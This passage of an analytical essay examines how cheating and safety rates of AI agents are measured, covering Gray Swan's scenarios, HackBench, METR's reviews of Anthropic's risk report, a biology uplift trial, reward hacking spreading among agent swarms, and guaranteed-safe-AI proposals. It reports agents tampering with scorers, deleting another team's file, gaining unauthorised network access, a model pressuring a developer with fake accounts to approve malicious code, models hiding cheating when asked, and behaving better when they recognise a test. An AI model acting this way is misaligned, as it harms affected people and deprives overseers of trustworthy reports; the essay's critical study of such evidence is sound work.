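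METR's October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review but didn't. In a separate assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. Readers of that assessment can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

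### What a cheating rate leaves out

Gray Swan gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

An average cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that Astra cheated in about one run in 125 on every task, or that it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A company planning to use the model for work resembling that one scenario would need to know which of these was true.

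The number of runs matters too. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but doesn't give the total. With one variant per scenario there would be 125 runs, and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. Sol's rate was 1.1%, so there must have been more runs. If Astra had cheated once in 125 independent runs, the upper bound on its true rate would be 3.7%, with 95% confidence. If it had cheated ten times in 1,250, the bound would be 1.4%. The gap between Astra and Sol could easily be chance with 125 runs, but the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, could not be chance with either number of runs.

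Running the same scenarios more times does not support a claim about other tasks, because the sample size for that claim is the number of scenarios. If cheating occurs in only one of 25 scenarios, the upper bound on the share of scenarios with cheating is still 17.6%, and that assumes the 25 are a random sample of the tasks people give to agents.

The scoring rule affects the rate at least as much. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A robotics lab would probably record that as property damage.

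*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much reported cheating rates can vary. Earlier audits of cybersecurity tests had found cheating in 0.3% of logs or 3.4% of successful runs. In its test of 22 models, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but 26.1% without cheating, so successful runs that involved cheating made up only about 15% of all runs.

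Measuring cheating also requires a way to detect it. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports on a benchmark from Meta that tests whether models can find the cheating in 169 agent logs. The logs averaged 264 commands each, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model scored about 65 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses cheats or flags honest commands. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs would add more to Astra's score than the entire reported rate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids human and AI judges by building cheats into the tasks that software can recognise automatically, but a model may still cheat in a way that nobody planted.

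The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the paper's results to high-stakes settings, which are different operating conditions. A high cheating rate on ordinary tasks is a good reason to worry about important ones, but a low rate is weaker evidence that a model will behave well when the stakes are different.

Reports from ordinary use have the opposite weakness. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. But the site has no count of the tasks agents carried out over the same period, so readers can't calculate a failure rate, just as they can't calculate a crash rate without mileage.

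### Training close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise *people* on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, was more useful and cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why.

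The first result resembles those of robot policies that did well in CALVIN while the blocks stayed in their official positions. A test score is better evidence of general behaviour when the training data was very different from the test, so a paper should describe how similar the two were and include at least one test that played no part in choosing the training method. Even then, "about zero" is a rate observed on one set of fictional dilemmas, and the paper should report how many runs it is based on.

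Outsiders can seldom check this themselves. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but developers can still write similar items and train on those.

### No significant difference

In the biology trial, a participant's success counts as the hazard, because an AI model that helps a novice finish the work could also help someone with bad intentions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use the internet with or without AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

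With so few completions, this result doesn't establish that AI gives novices no help. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rate runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher, and an increase of 7 points would double the rate. By the formula used earlier for comparing two robot policies, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

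The other results lean slightly towards a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it didn't test the more capable models that have replaced them.

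### What changes when the system is software

A lab can run thousands of trials of an AI agent overnight because no one has to reset a table between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) used 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. The 2,995 trials that would take a robotics lab weeks cost little with AI agents, so there is little excuse for reporting only 20 runs of a chatbot.

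Samples are still small where the evidence comes from people. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns an earlier verdict that relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its summary of that review, METR (2026) points out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence that the model was not capable enough.

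A large number of runs can also be misleading if few of them gave the system a chance to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and found three incidents. The fourth was in runs with internet access that it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny rate, but a model without internet access could not have broken into anything outside the test, just as a robot cannot hit an operator who stands behind a screen.

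A more fundamental difference is that a language model may recognise a test. A robot policy can depend on the lab's lighting, but it can't recognise an evaluation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. A lab would then measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the real one. Running 10,000 tests would make the lab more confident in this figure without correcting it, because test runs and real ones are not exchangeable.

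Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report. It was also METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a practical case in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

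Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't establish whether it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a UK institute caught all five models it tested cheating on security tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

A system's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation can also be dangerous. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude was told during the evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Roboticists worry about a different problem, that a simulation will differ from the world.

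Many harms from language models also have no agreed physical measure. Two labs can compare a push on the chest using the force limit of 140 newtons, but a misleading answer or an attempt to avoid oversight has no comparable unit. Reward Hacking in the Wild defines a severe incident as one with "irreversible or critical harm", and two careful readers could disagree about whether a lost week of work qualifies. A complete software transcript does preserve most of what happened, though, so other researchers can count the failures again under their own definitions more easily than they could from a robot's log.

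Finally, copies of one model can fail together. Robots that share a policy also share its flaws, but a company can start thousands of copies of a language model within minutes, and those copies can read one another's work. Vaid found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

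This makes such agents poor substitutes for independent trials. If the correlation between agents in a network were only 0.1, the design effect would be 26.5, and 256 agents would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. For the same reason, a test of agents working alone can't support a claim about a team, even if every agent runs the same model.

### Proofs for general AI systems

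Some researchers want guarantees that don't depend on test runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For the braking robot, the world model is the equation for its speed and distance, the specification is that it never touches the wall, and the proof uses a barrier function.

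The proposal therefore has the same modelling problem as robotics, since a correct proof covers only the world its equations describe. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this is a severe obstacle. Proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a model of people, biology or whole societies detailed enough to prove that an AI system will not harm them. Nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough either.

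Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate much of this. They require the world model to be accurate enough only about the things the specification mentions. The model can include its own uncertainty, or deliberately allow for more outcomes than are possible, as reachability analysis does. Human experts can inspect an explicit model in ways they can't inspect a neural network, and AI could help write it. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler, safer system when the two don't match, much as Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did.

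The reply is convincing for tasks with clear rules. A file system is easier to model exactly than friction, so a filter could provably stop an agent from deleting any file that another team has marked as in use. The guarantee would still depend on teams marking their files. Anthropic's misconfigured tests also show that even a simple assumption, such as "this computer has no internet access", can be false.

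This kind of safety proof is much less convincing for a system that talks to people. A car's planner needed a limit on how strongly a pedestrian could react to it, which was already hard to establish on a real street. A model of someone reading advice would have to cover everything that person might do next. If the limits are too narrow, the proof will miss real harms, but if they are wide enough to include every reaction, the verifier will reject almost any useful answer. Proponents could respond by restricting the AI to outputs whose effects engineers can model, such as a schedule for a power grid. That would make a proof more plausible, but it would rule out most of what people now use language models for.
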